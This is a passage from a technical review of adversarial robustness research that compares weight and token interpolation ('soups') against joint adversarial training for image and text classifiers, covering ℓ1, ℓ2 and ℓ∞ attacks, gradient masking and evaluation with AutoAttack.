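Fine-tuning against ℓ1 attacks greatly reduces accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on both datasets. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks varies much less, and it rises even when the fine-tuning uses only ℓ1 attacks.

### Mixing two networks

Croce and colleagues tested the mixture w·θ_∞ + (1−w)·θ_{∞→nominal} with the ViT-B16 on ImageNet. This is the most relevant mixture for choosing between clean and robust accuracy. At w = 1 it is the ℓ∞-trained network, with about 77% clean accuracy and 57% under attack. As w falls to 0, clean accuracy rises to about 81% and robust accuracy drops to around 10% or less. Both change smoothly in between, without the collapse that Rebuffi and colleagues found for separately trained networks.

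Croce and colleagues plot the curve but don't compare it with the chord. They report that longer fine-tuning improves the curve, but this is partly because the fine-tuned copy itself gets better on clean images, so it isn't clear that the mixing works any better.

On CIFAR-10, one network was trained for each of the three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1) and then fine-tuned separately for each of the other two, which gives six lines to interpolate along. From θ_∞ to θ_{∞→1}, ℓ∞ accuracy falls steadily from the low fifties to about 30%, while ℓ1 accuracy rises from under 20% to about 60%. In pairs that include ℓ2, however, some interpolated networks are more robust than both endpoints, even against the attack that one endpoint was trained on.

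The ImageNet results were similar. There, Croce and colleagues also mixed θ_{∞→2} with θ_{∞→1}, leaving out the network both were fine-tuned from. This worked too, so the mixture doesn't have to include that original network.

### Training one network on several attacks

The obvious alternative to a soup is to train a single network against several kinds of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed a method that later papers call MAX. For every training image it runs one attack per norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

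$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta_p(x)} L\big(f(\theta,x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

With three norms, this takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, avoided most of that computation with stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which picks one norm at random for each batch of images and runs only that attack. They conjectured that training has to cover all the attacks over time but needn't use all of them on each image.

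Croce and colleagues fine-tuned networks with MAX and SAT for each pair of norms and compared them with the soups. MAX favoured accuracy under the harder of the two attacks and lost some accuracy under the other, as expected from a method that always trains on the worst case. For ℓ∞ with ℓ1, the networks from both methods had higher ℓ1 accuracy than a soup with the same ℓ∞ accuracy. For the other pairs, joint training and soups did about equally well.

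A toy problem from Tramèr and Boneh shows why ℓ∞ and ℓ1 may be the hardest pair to combine. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₀, equals the label with probability p₀. Each of d further features is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A classifier can rely on x₀ or on the sum of the weak features:

- An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η, which reverses the sign of its average. If d is large, 2η is far too small to flip x₀.
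- An ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 can spend the whole budget on x₀ and flip it. The sum of the weak features has an average size of dη = α√d, so for large d a change of 2 hardly matters.

Relying on x₀ therefore protects against the ℓ∞ attack, and relying on the sum protects against the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this problem can get its average error over the two attacks below 1/2, the error of a classifier that ignores the image. The conflict is clearly less severe for real images, since joint training works on them to some extent. But in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained to resist several attacks usually had error 5 to 10 points higher than networks trained for each attack alone.

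If the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks rely on different features, it makes sense that a soup of them does worse than joint training. Joint training with MAX can search all possible weights for ones that resist both attacks, while the soup is limited to the straight line between two networks, neither of which was trained to resist both.

The soup does let its owner change the balance at any time without training. With SAT, one could shift the balance by picking one attack more often, but every new setting requires another training run. The owner can also extend the soup to a new kind of attack later by fine-tuning one more copy and adding it to the mixture.

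Joint fine-tuning also takes little compute. The quick fine-tuning paper introduced E-AT, a relative of SAT that alternates between only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and picks the one that currently succeeds more often. On a ResNet-18, an epoch of E-AT took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for ordinary ℓ∞ training and 466 for MAX. A soup of two norms also needs at least one round of adversarial fine-tuning, so a user who wants a single fixed balance between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 saves little or no compute by mixing and gets a worse network. A soup is useful when someone needs several settings or doesn't yet know which one they will need, but they must still attack each candidate mixture to measure its robustness.

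### Mixing three networks

A defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker will use cares about union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under all three attacks. It can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. Union accuracy is therefore at most 34.0% for every CIFAR-10 network in the table of fine-tuned copies above, although each scores at least 65% under the attack it last trained against.

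Croce and colleagues mixed θ_∞, θ_{∞→2} and θ_{∞→1} using nonnegative coefficients in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 mixtures. Changing the coefficients smoothly shifted the balance of robustness between the norms. On CIFAR-10, the best union accuracy came from mixing only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks. This mixture had higher union accuracy than either network alone. Choosing between the two networks at random could not achieve this if the attacker saw the choice, but might if the choice were hidden.

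Why would the ℓ2 network be unnecessary? The quick fine-tuning paper gives a geometric reason, which is exact for linear classifiers. The decision boundary of a linear classifier is a flat wall. Suppose the wall is far enough from an image to clear both the ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε_∞ around it. If u is the direction perpendicular to the wall, with Euclidean length 1, the ℓ1 ball reaches a distance of ε₁‖u‖_∞ towards the wall and the ℓ∞ ball reaches ε_∞‖u‖₁. The distance to the wall is therefore at least

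$$\max\big(\varepsilon_1\|u\|_\infty,\;\varepsilon_\infty\|u\|_1\big)\;\ge\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\,\|u\|_\infty\|u\|_1}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$$

The first step holds because the larger of two numbers is at least their geometric mean, and the second because ‖u‖_∞‖u‖₁ is at least ‖u‖₂² = 1. So the classifier is also robust to every ℓ2 attack of radius less than √(ε₁ε_∞).

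On CIFAR-10, this radius is about 0.61, and the ℓ2 attacks use a smaller one, 128/255, or about 0.50. The rule seems to hold roughly for deep networks, even though they aren't linear. When the quick fine-tuning paper varied ε₁ and ε_∞ while keeping their product constant, ℓ2 robustness barely changed.

The rule also predicts when leaving out ℓ2 should fail. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 to 1.5, well beyond 0.61. In networks trained from scratch, E-AT then reached only 25.5% union accuracy, while MAX, which does train on ℓ2 attacks, reached 35.6%. A soup of only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks would probably have the same weakness.

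For ImageNet, √(ε₁ε_∞) is exactly 2, half the ℓ2 radius that Croce and colleagues used. They still report similar patterns for ImageNet soups of both the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B16. With the ViT-B16, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks stayed between roughly 42% and 46% across the mixtures, while union accuracy stayed below 40%. ℓ1 attacks limited union accuracy the most, so the larger ℓ2 radius made little difference to it.

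The best CIFAR-10 soup had a union accuracy of 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a network fine-tuned with MAX. Croce and colleagues measured this on 1,000 images, which gives each figure a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 5.2-point gap is probably real. The comparison also favored the soup, because it was the best of 21 candidates and the MAX network was not selected this way.

Joint training can also exceed 47.2%. Jiang and Singh added a penalty to a MAX-style loss. When the network correctly labels the ℓ∞-attacked version of an image, the penalty pulls its output on the ℓ1-attacked version towards the same answer. They used this loss to fine-tune a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture used in the soups, and reached a union accuracy of 52.9%. Their starting network had seen extra training images, which probably accounts for part of the difference. *S2O* (2026) adds a further penalty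 based on weight statistics and reports the best union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two other sets of radii.

### Curved paths between the norms

A curve can also connect an ℓ∞ network with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 one. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, learned Bézier curves between CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained separately against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Between its ends, a curve trained on clean images lost most of the robustness to both attacks, while one trained on attacked images kept it. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) introduced ERMC, a method that needs less computation. It fine-tunes the first network to get the second, as Croce and colleagues do, then learns a curve between them and keeps the point with the best accuracy under the worse of the two attacks.

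*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared ERMC with MSD, a variant of MAX that needs less compute and chooses among the norms at every step of the attack. On CIFAR-100, with the same architecture as in the soups, ERMC did better under ℓ2 attacks (35.90% against 33.16%), slightly better under ℓ∞ attacks (18.32% against 17.63%), and much worse under ℓ1 attacks (17.42% against 24.85%). So even training a flexible curve on attacked images did not clearly beat joint training.

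Zhang and Wang found that ℓ2 accuracy peaked at two points between the ends of their own curve from an ℓ1 to an ℓ∞ network. ℓ2 robustness was also highest in the middle for the soups. They then built a network that keeps alternative versions of its most sensitive layers, taken from different points on the curve, and uses a small router to choose among them for each image. After fine-tuning, its union accuracy was 2.37 points higher than the better of ERMC and MSD on CIFAR-100, and 2.13 points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This method needs a larger network and more training, which a soup avoids.

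### Beating a specialist at its own norm

Croce and colleagues also looked for mixtures that resist ℓ∞ attacks better than θ_∞ itself. They varied w in w·θ_∞ + (1−w)·θ_{∞→2}, where θ_{∞→2} is a copy of θ_∞ fine-tuned for ℓ2 attacks. Even though this copy was less accurate than θ_∞ under ℓ∞ attacks, the best ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 came at w = 0.9 rather than at w = 1, which is θ_∞ alone.

On ImageNet the best weight was above 1. At w = 1.2, for example, the mixture is

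$$1.2\,\theta_\infty - 0.2\,\theta_{\infty\to2} \;=\; \theta_\infty - 0.2\,(\theta_{\infty\to2}-\theta_\infty)$$

The bracket on the right is the change that ℓ2 fine-tuning made to the weights. Extrapolation here subtracts a fifth of that change.

The two results look like opposites, but the quadratic approximation from the previous section covers both. Let s = 1−w be the share of the ℓ2 copy, d the difference θ_{∞→2} − θ_∞, and g and H the gradient and Hessian of the ℓ∞ loss at θ_∞. The loss along the line is lowest at

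$$s^* = -\,\frac{g^{\top}d}{d^{\top}Hd}$$

Training minimises the loss on the training images, so the loss on attacked test images still has some slope at θ_∞. If θ_∞ were an exact minimum of that test loss, g would be zero and no mixture could improve on it. The best w is below 1 if the test loss slopes down towards the ℓ2 copy, as on CIFAR-10, and above 1 if it slopes down in the other direction, as on ImageNet.

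Croce and colleagues don't say why the slope should differ between the datasets, but one possible explanation is overfitting. Long adversarial training on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10 tends to overfit, and averaging with a slightly different network may undo some of that. The ImageNet training already kept a running average of the weights, so that model may have had less to gain from further averaging. A simple control, which Croce and colleagues don't report, would be to fine-tune a copy of θ_∞ for the same time on more ℓ∞ attacks and average it with θ_∞. If accuracy rose by as much, the gain would not be due to the ℓ2 attacks.

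The gains are also small. On ImageNet, ℓ∞ accuracy stays near 57.5% for weights between about 0.95 and 1.3, varying by roughly half a point. Half a point is 25 of the 5,000 images, and the best weight was picked on those same images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy varies by about five points for weights between 0.6 and 1.1. If the curve is roughly a parabola with its top at 0.9, most of that variation is the drop at 0.6, and the gain over the original network is again only about half a point. The experiment is a good reason to include weights outside the range from 0 to 1 in a search, but it is weak evidence that extrapolation makes a network more robust.

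### How far to trust the attacks

All these robust accuracies depend on how good the attack was. Perturbations made for θ_∞ might fail against a mixture merely because its weights are different, which would make the mixture look robust when it isn't. Attacking each mixture afresh, with perturbations computed from its own gradients, avoids this mistake.

A fresh attack on the soup can still fail if the soup's gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses, a problem known as gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on gradient-based ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It seemed to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Joint training can therefore produce gradient masking instead of robustness. A soup isn't trained at its final weights, so training can't directly cause masking there, but the soup might inherit it from its ingredients.

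AutoPGD, the attack that Croce and colleagues used, removes two common causes of failure in ordinary PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to choose its own step size. It starts with large steps, checks its progress at set points, and if progress has stalled it halves the step and restarts from the best perturbation so far. They also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

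$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_i is the network's raw score for class i, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio. This is useful for soups because averaging weights can change the scale of a network's outputs, and an attack that depended on this scale could be stronger against some mixtures than others. Croce and colleagues used this loss for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but kept cross-entropy for ℓ1.

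Most of their tests ran AutoPGD for 40 steps. For the three-network soups on CIFAR-10, they used 100 steps and five random restarts, and aimed the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks at specific wrong classes, so the union figure of 42.0% is better tested than the two-network curves. The standard test, AutoAttack, adds two other kinds of attack to AutoPGD, one of which uses no gradients. In Croce and Hein's own trials on more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of nearly all of them, 13 by more than ten points. They recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence.

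The quick fine-tuning paper argues that AutoPGD alone is accurate for adversarially trained networks. The same is likely true of soups, which are closely related to these networks, but the evidence comes from tests of trained networks, not mixtures. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combined newer attacks into ensembles and found ℓ2 robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did, on average across 13 models. An error of that size would hardly affect the gap between the soup and MAX or the broad shape of the curves, but it could easily erase a half-point gain from extrapolation if the attack misses slightly more on one mixture than on another.

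The results also hold only for the chosen radii. *Adversarial Frontiers* found that the ranking of defences can change with the size of the perturbation, so a soup that does worse than MAX at one radius might do better at another. An attacker could also combine norms, for instance by adding an ℓ∞ perturbation and an ℓ1 perturbation, each at half its allowed size. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for linear classifiers this is no more effective than the stronger of the two pure attacks, and their jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way. Croce and colleagues didn't test their soups against combined attacks.

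## Interpolating only the classification token

Croce and colleagues needed two complete sets of weights for each mixture. Rebuffi and colleagues had already shown that almost all of the second set is unnecessary. They trained a single ViT-B16 on both clean and attacked images and gave it two versions of its classification token, which makes up 768 of the model's 86 million weights. Their soups average only the two versions of this token.

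### One network with two settings

A Vision Transformer turns each patch of an image into a token, which for the ViT-B16 is a vector of 768 numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 tokens. The network adds one more, the classification token, whose starting value is a trained weight and is the same for every image. In each layer, every token takes in information from the others.

In the original design, the classifier takes the final classification token as its input. Rebuffi and colleagues instead apply the classifier to the mean of the other 196 tokens. The classification token can therefore affect the prediction only by influencing how the network processes the image.

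They train one version of this token on clean images and another on attacked images. With φ_clean and φ_adv for the two versions and ψ for all the other weights, the co-training loss is

$$\alpha\,L\big(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}),\,y\big) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}}),\,y\big)$$

Training is nominal when α is 1 and adversarial when α is 0. The attack is the same two-step PGD used for the adversarially trained ViT-B16. After training, the user runs the network in clean mode by choosing the clean token or in robust mode by choosing the adversarial token.

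### What goes wrong when the network shares everything

The method fails without the second classification token. A ViT-B16 co-trained with all weights shared reached 82.37% clean accuracy but 0% under a 40-step PGD attack, even though attacked images contributed half of its loss.

The idea of keeping a few weights separate comes from AdvProp, a training method introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) to raise clean accuracy. AdvProp gives the network a second set of batch normalization layers for attacked images and discards it after training. A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from its inputs and divides them by a standard deviation, both computed over a batch of images, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. With EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, AdvProp raised accuracy on ImageNet from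 84.5% to 85.2% and on ImageNet-A from 37.7% to 44.7%.

Xie and colleagues attributed the benefit to the batch statistics, arguing that clean and attacked images have different means and standard deviations, so a shared estimate suits neither. But Rebuffi and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with shared statistics and separate scales and offsets was as robust as one trained with AdvProp. They also tried two kinds of normalization that compute statistics separately for each image, so mixing clean and attacked images can't distort them. Networks with these kinds of normalization still lost their robustness unless the scales and offsets were separate.

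In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two components separately with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. For models with two sets of layers, the results use the set for attacked images.

| Batch statistics | Scales and offsets | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | Shared | 7.03% | 0.48% |
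| Separate | Shared | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Shared | Separate | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Separate | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Separate scales and offsets are enough at both radii, so Rebuffi and colleagues were right that separate statistics aren't necessary. However, separate statistics do nearly as well at the smaller radius.

The fully shared network also shows that the failure comes from gradient masking, described in the previous section. At radius 16/255 it scored 29.86% under ten-step PGD, close to the 31.67% of the network with everything separate, but only 0.48% under AutoAttack. It had learned to defeat attacks like the one used in its training without becoming robust, probably because gradient masking lowers both halves of the loss at once, whereas real robustness reduces clean accuracy.

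Zhang and colleagues prevented the failure without separate weights by penalizing the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. A fully shared network can therefore be robust, but only with one fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With separate weights, the same architecture kept 94.18% clean accuracy in its clean mode.

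The choice of which weights to duplicate makes little difference. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried keeping two copies of other sets of weights: the patch-embedding layer (591,000 extra parameters), the position embeddings (151,000), and all the normalization scales and offsets (38,000). With α at 0.5, clean accuracy in clean mode was between 83.51% and 83.65% for these three sets and 83.56% for the classification token. Robust accuracy in robust mode was between 49.99% and 50.69% for the three sets and 49.87% for the token. They leave open why the token's 768 extra parameters are enough.

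The training attack matters much more. Replacing two-step PGD with either of two one-step attacks left the robust mode with no robustness and lowered clean accuracy in clean mode to about 81%, below that of nominal training. Using five steps instead of two raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### How good the two modes are

Rebuffi and colleagues varied α in steps of 0.1. Lowering α from 1 to 0.4 improved both modes, and only values from 0 to 0.4 were on the frontier. At α = 0.4, the model had 83.76% clean accuracy and practically no robustness in clean mode. In robust mode, it had 78.25% clean accuracy and 52.19% robust accuracy.

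The clean mode beats the nominal network by 1.12 points on clean images. The robust mode is 1.37 points better than the adversarially trained network on clean images but 4 points worse under attack.

This already passes the test posed at the start, which was to keep clearly more than 28.1% robust accuracy at 79.76% clean accuracy. Randomly choosing the robust mode 72.6% of the time and the clean mode otherwise gives 79.76% clean accuracy and at least 0.726 × 52.19%, or 37.9%, robust accuracy. That is almost ten points above the guarantee for choosing randomly between the separately trained networks, so co-training improves on the chord even without any averaging.

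### Mixing the two tokens

The soup uses the token

$$\phi_\beta = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

and leaves all other weights alone. Here β is the clean share, so it runs in the opposite direction to w in the earlier sections. As β rises from 0 to 1, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls smoothly, without the collapse seen in mixtures of independent networks. The other three choices of separate weights work equally well. Rebuffi and colleagues plot the robust accuracy of these soups but don't compare it with the chord.

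It is surprising that the mixtures work at all, because the two tokens are not close to each other. The angle between them is about 82 degrees, a cosine of 0.14. Two random vectors of 768 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the tokens are only a little more alike than unrelated ones. If they have the same length, their equal average is about a quarter shorter than either and 41 degrees away from both. The network was not trained with such a token. Evidently, sharing the other 86 million weights matters more than how close the two tokens are.

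Because the tokens point in such different directions, Rebuffi and colleagues could also vary the proportion of each independently, without requiring the two to sum to one. Clean and robust accuracy changed mainly along the line of soups, where the proportions do sum to one. The best compromises between clean and robust accuracy gave the adversarial token more weight than the clean one.

They also tried extrapolation, which they describe as an anecdote. At β = 1.05, clean accuracy was 83.81% instead of 83.76%, and at β = −0.05, robust accuracy was 52.26% instead of 52.19%. On 50,000 test images these gains amount to 25 and 35 images, too few to show that extrapolation helps.

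### The mixtures on natural shifts

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the soups that Rebuffi and colleagues tested on ImageNet and its variants. Each column shows results for one value of β.

| Test set | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78.25 | 78.63 | 79.14 | 79.74 | 80.50 | 81.49 | 82.38 | 83.05 | 83.54 | 83.69 | 83.76 |
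| ReaL | 84.73 | 85.03 | 85.40 | 85.89 | 86.47 | 87.18 | 87.76 | 88.26 | 88.46 | 88.50 | 88.52 |
| V2 | 66.04 | 66.49 | 67.13 | 67.95 | 68.91 | 70.21 | 71.43 | 72.41 | 72.94 | 73.48 | 73.53 |
| A | 13.39 | 14.00 | 15.11 | 16.96 | 19.60 | 23.56 | 28.63 | 33.72 | 36.79 | 38.23 | 38.37 |
| R | 55.23 | 55.31 | 55.23 | 55.40 | 55.55 | 55.64 | 55.58 | 55.43 | 55.07 | 54.74 | 54.43 |
| Sketch | 39.62 | 39.79 | 40.00 | 40.26 | 40.47 | 40.70 | 40.98 | 41.19 | 41.22 | 41.17 | 41.15 |
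| Conflict Stimuli | 56.48 | 55.70 | 54.37 | 53.36 | 51.09 | 49.14 | 46.88 | 44.38 | 41.64 | 40.00 | 39.77 |
| C | 56.67 | 57.26 | 58.23 | 59.73 | 61.91 | 64.74 | 67.52 | 69.27 | 69.97 | 70.07 | 69.92 |
| Mean | 56.30 | 56.53 | 56.83 | 57.41 | 58.06 | 59.08 | 60.15 | 60.96 | 61.20 | 61.23 | 61.18 |

Accuracy on ImageNet, ReaL, V2 and A rises monotonically with the clean share, but on Conflict Stimuli it falls from 56.48% to 39.77%, also monotonically. On R, C and Sketch, accuracy peaks at an intermediate share, where the best soup beats the better of the two modes by only 0.41, 0.15 and 0.07 points, respectively.

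The chord, which at β = 0.5 is the mean of the two modes' scores, is a more demanding comparison. The table below also gives the scores from averaging the two modes' output probabilities instead of their tokens.

| Test set | Mean of the two modes | Averaged tokens | Averaged outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 81.01% | 81.49% | 83.24% |
| ReaL | 86.63% | 87.18% | 88.39% |
| V2 | 69.79% | 70.21% | 72.88% |
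| A | 25.88% | 23.56% | 32.13% |
| R | 54.83% | 55.64% | 56.65% |
| Sketch | 40.39% | 40.70% | 41.28% |
| Conflict Stimuli | 48.13% | 49.14% | 51.41% |
| C | 63.30% | 64.74% | 69.79% |

The averaged token scores above the chord on seven of the eight sets and 2.3 points below it on ImageNet-A, where the network still behaves mostly as it does in robust mode.

Most of these scores follow an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle, so the midpoint alone does not describe them fully. ImageNet accuracy is slightly below the chord up to β = 0.3 and above it from 0.4 on. ImageNet-A accuracy also starts below its chord but crosses it later, between 0.5 and 0.6, and is almost three points above it at β = 0.7.

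A score above the chord at one value of β could just reflect how the mixtures are spaced along β, so comparing accuracy on two test sets directly is safer. At β = 0.7, the soup scores 83.05% on ImageNet and 44.38% on Conflict Stimuli. Choosing randomly between the two modes, with the odds set to match the soup's ImageNet accuracy, would score 41.9% on Conflict Stimuli, about 2.5 points lower. On ImageNet-A and Conflict Stimuli, the soup can do worse than random choice. At β = 0.4, it scores 19.60% on ImageNet-A and 51.09% on Conflict Stimuli, while random choice with the same ImageNet-A accuracy would score 52.3% on Conflict Stimuli. Neither gap is conclusive, because Conflict Stimuli has only 1,280 images and each score on it has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

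### How much of the gain comes from averaging

The soup at β = 0.9 has the best mean accuracy, 61.23%. Rebuffi and colleagues compare it with several other ViT-B16 models trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Mean over the eight sets |
| --- | --- |
| Nominal | 55.84% |
| Adversarially trained | 56.09% |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 57.23% |
| Pyramid-AT | 58.86% |
| Nominal and adversarially trained networks, outputs averaged | 58.99% |
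| Co-trained, clean mode | 61.18% |
| Co-trained, best soup | 61.23% |
| Co-trained, outputs of the two modes averaged | 62.18% |

A masked autoencoder first learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Pyramid-AT co-trains a fully shared network on clean images and a special kind of attacked image. The soup beats the masked autoencoder by 4.00 points, the figure in Rebuffi and colleagues' abstract, but the clean mode beats it by 3.95 points without any averaging. The remaining 0.05 points could easily come from choosing the best of eleven values of β on the test sets.

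Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from co-training. The clean mode does better than the nominal network on all eight sets, including by 1.12 points on ImageNet, 5.47 on ImageNet-C, 6.49 on ImageNet-R, 6.72 on ImageNet-Sketch, 9.30 on Conflict Stimuli and 10.34 on ImageNet-A. The gain on ImageNet-A is the most striking, since adversarial training alone lowered accuracy there by almost 16 points. The robust mode gains little from co-training, with a mean of 56.30% compared with 56.09% for the adversarially trained network.

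Rebuffi and colleagues also tested how well the co-trained network transfers to five smaller datasets, starting from different mixtures of the tokens. When they fine-tuned all the weights, mean accuracy was between 88.28% and 88.40% for every mixture, compared with 87.35% when they started from the nominal network. When they retrained only the final classifier, accuracy rose steadily with the clean token's share, from 72.65% in robust mode to 79.27% in clean mode.

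The separate token also seems to contribute to the gain from co-training. When Rebuffi and colleagues used the Pyramid-AT attack with two tokens, the best soup had a mean of 60.49%, 1.63 points higher than the fully shared Pyramid-AT network.

Co-training takes about four times as much computation as nominal training. For each image, the network needs two passes to build the attack, one to learn from the attacked image and one to learn from the clean image. AdvProp, which uses five attack steps by default, takes about seven times as much computation as nominal training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that AdvProp's accuracy drops severely if training stops after 15 epochs to save compute. Some of the gain over the nominal network might therefore come from the extra computation, and a longer nominal run would be a fairer comparison.

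### Averaging outputs instead of tokens

Averaging the outputs of the two modes works better than averaging their tokens. The best mean, 62.18%, comes at a clean share of 0.7 and is one point above the clean mode. Rebuffi and colleagues also found a better frontier between clean and robust accuracy this way. Averaging outputs requires running the network twice for every image, but storing only one network and one extra token.

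The two methods differ most when the clean share is small. Giving the clean mode a tenth of the vote raises accuracy on ImageNet-A from 13.39% to 21.23%, whereas moving the classification token a tenth of the way to the clean token raises it only to 14.00%. Differences in confidence probably explain the gap. If the robust mode spreads its probability over several classes and the clean mode is nearly certain of one, a small vote is enough to decide the prediction.

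Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, built a method on this effect. They observed that robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust network gets a share λ of the vote, and the attacker makes the nominal network put all its probability on a wrong class. The mixture still gives the correct answer if

$$\lambda\,m > 1-\lambda, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m > \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

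where m is the robust network's margin, the gap between its probability for the correct class and for the next most likely one. With λ = 0.8, a margin above 0.25 is safe whatever happens to the nominal network. With λ = 0.5, no margin is large enough.

MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's scores in a way that raises the confidence of its high-confidence predictions and lowers that of its low-confidence ones. After an attack on the robust network generates the necessary data, a search over 512 combinations sets the transformation's three parameters in seconds. On CIFAR-100, the method gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of accuracy under a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture. On ImageNet, it reduced the robust network's errors on clean images by 12% and increased its errors under attack by less than 3%.

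Unlike a soup, such a mixture can combine any two classifiers, whatever their architecture and origin. It also needn't double the computation, because the nominal network can be much smaller than the robust one. The smallest reported increase was about 25%. The token soup is still better when even that is too much, or when someone plans to train a new network anyway.

### Dials that someone has to train

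In a token soup, the settings between the two modes need no training of their own, since training covers only the ends. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, had earlier made a network adjustable by training it at every setting. The network receives the weight of the adversarial loss as an extra input. During training, they draw this weight at random and also use it in the loss, so the network learns to behave as if trained for whichever value it receives. Small auxiliary networks turn the value into a scale and an offset for each channel.

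This didn't work well until the network had separate batch normalization layers, one set for an adversarial weight of exactly zero and another for all other values. Networks trained without any attacked images had very different batch normalization statistics from the rest, even from those trained with an adversarial weight of 0.1. With this change, the single network matched or beat networks trained separately for each setting. Nobody seems to have compared it directly with a token soup, which is simpler but isn't trained to perform well at intermediate settings.

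Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, tried to add robustness through tokens alone. They froze the weights of DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained without labels, and trained ten extra tokens on 1,600 images. For the base-sized model, clean accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 83.4% to 83.1%, while accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 50.0%. But they computed the attacks on the original network, assuming that the tokens stay secret. This threat model is much weaker than the one used for the token soups, where the attacker knows everything, so the result doesn't show that a few tokens can make a nominal network robust. Rebuffi and colleagues used attacked images throughout the training of their network's shared weights, and the token probably only selects robustness that those weights already have.

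### Mixing adapters in text classifiers

*Adapters Mixup* (Nguyen and Le, 2024) applied a similar idea to text. Nguyen and Le froze the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa and inserted small extra layers, called adapters. They trained one set of adapters on clean texts and another on texts that an attacker had altered by swapping or misspelling words. The method mixes the two sets in a proportion that it chooses for each text.

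The choice depends on how uncertain the model is, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. For the clean adapter, the rule is

$$\beta_{\text{clean}}(x) = \frac{H_{\max}-H(x)}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}$$

where H_max and H_min are the highest and lowest entropies on 100 clean training texts. A confident prediction moves the mixture towards the clean adapter and an uncertain one towards the adversarial adapter. The final β averages this value with a similar one from the adversarial adapter.

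The table shows the results for RoBERTa, averaged over five tasks and four word-swapping attacks.

| Method | Clean texts | Attacked texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on clean texts only | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Trained on attacked texts only | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| One model trained on both | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Equal average of whole models | 77.1% | 59.8% |
| Equal average of adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% |
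| Adapters Mixup | 91.6% | 71.4% |

A fixed, equal average of the adapters does far better than the chord between the two single-purpose models, which is at 73.7% on clean texts and 59.8% on attacked ones. It also slightly beats joint training. Averaging whole models only matches the chord on attacked texts. As with the classification token, mixing works better when the two models differ in only a few weights.

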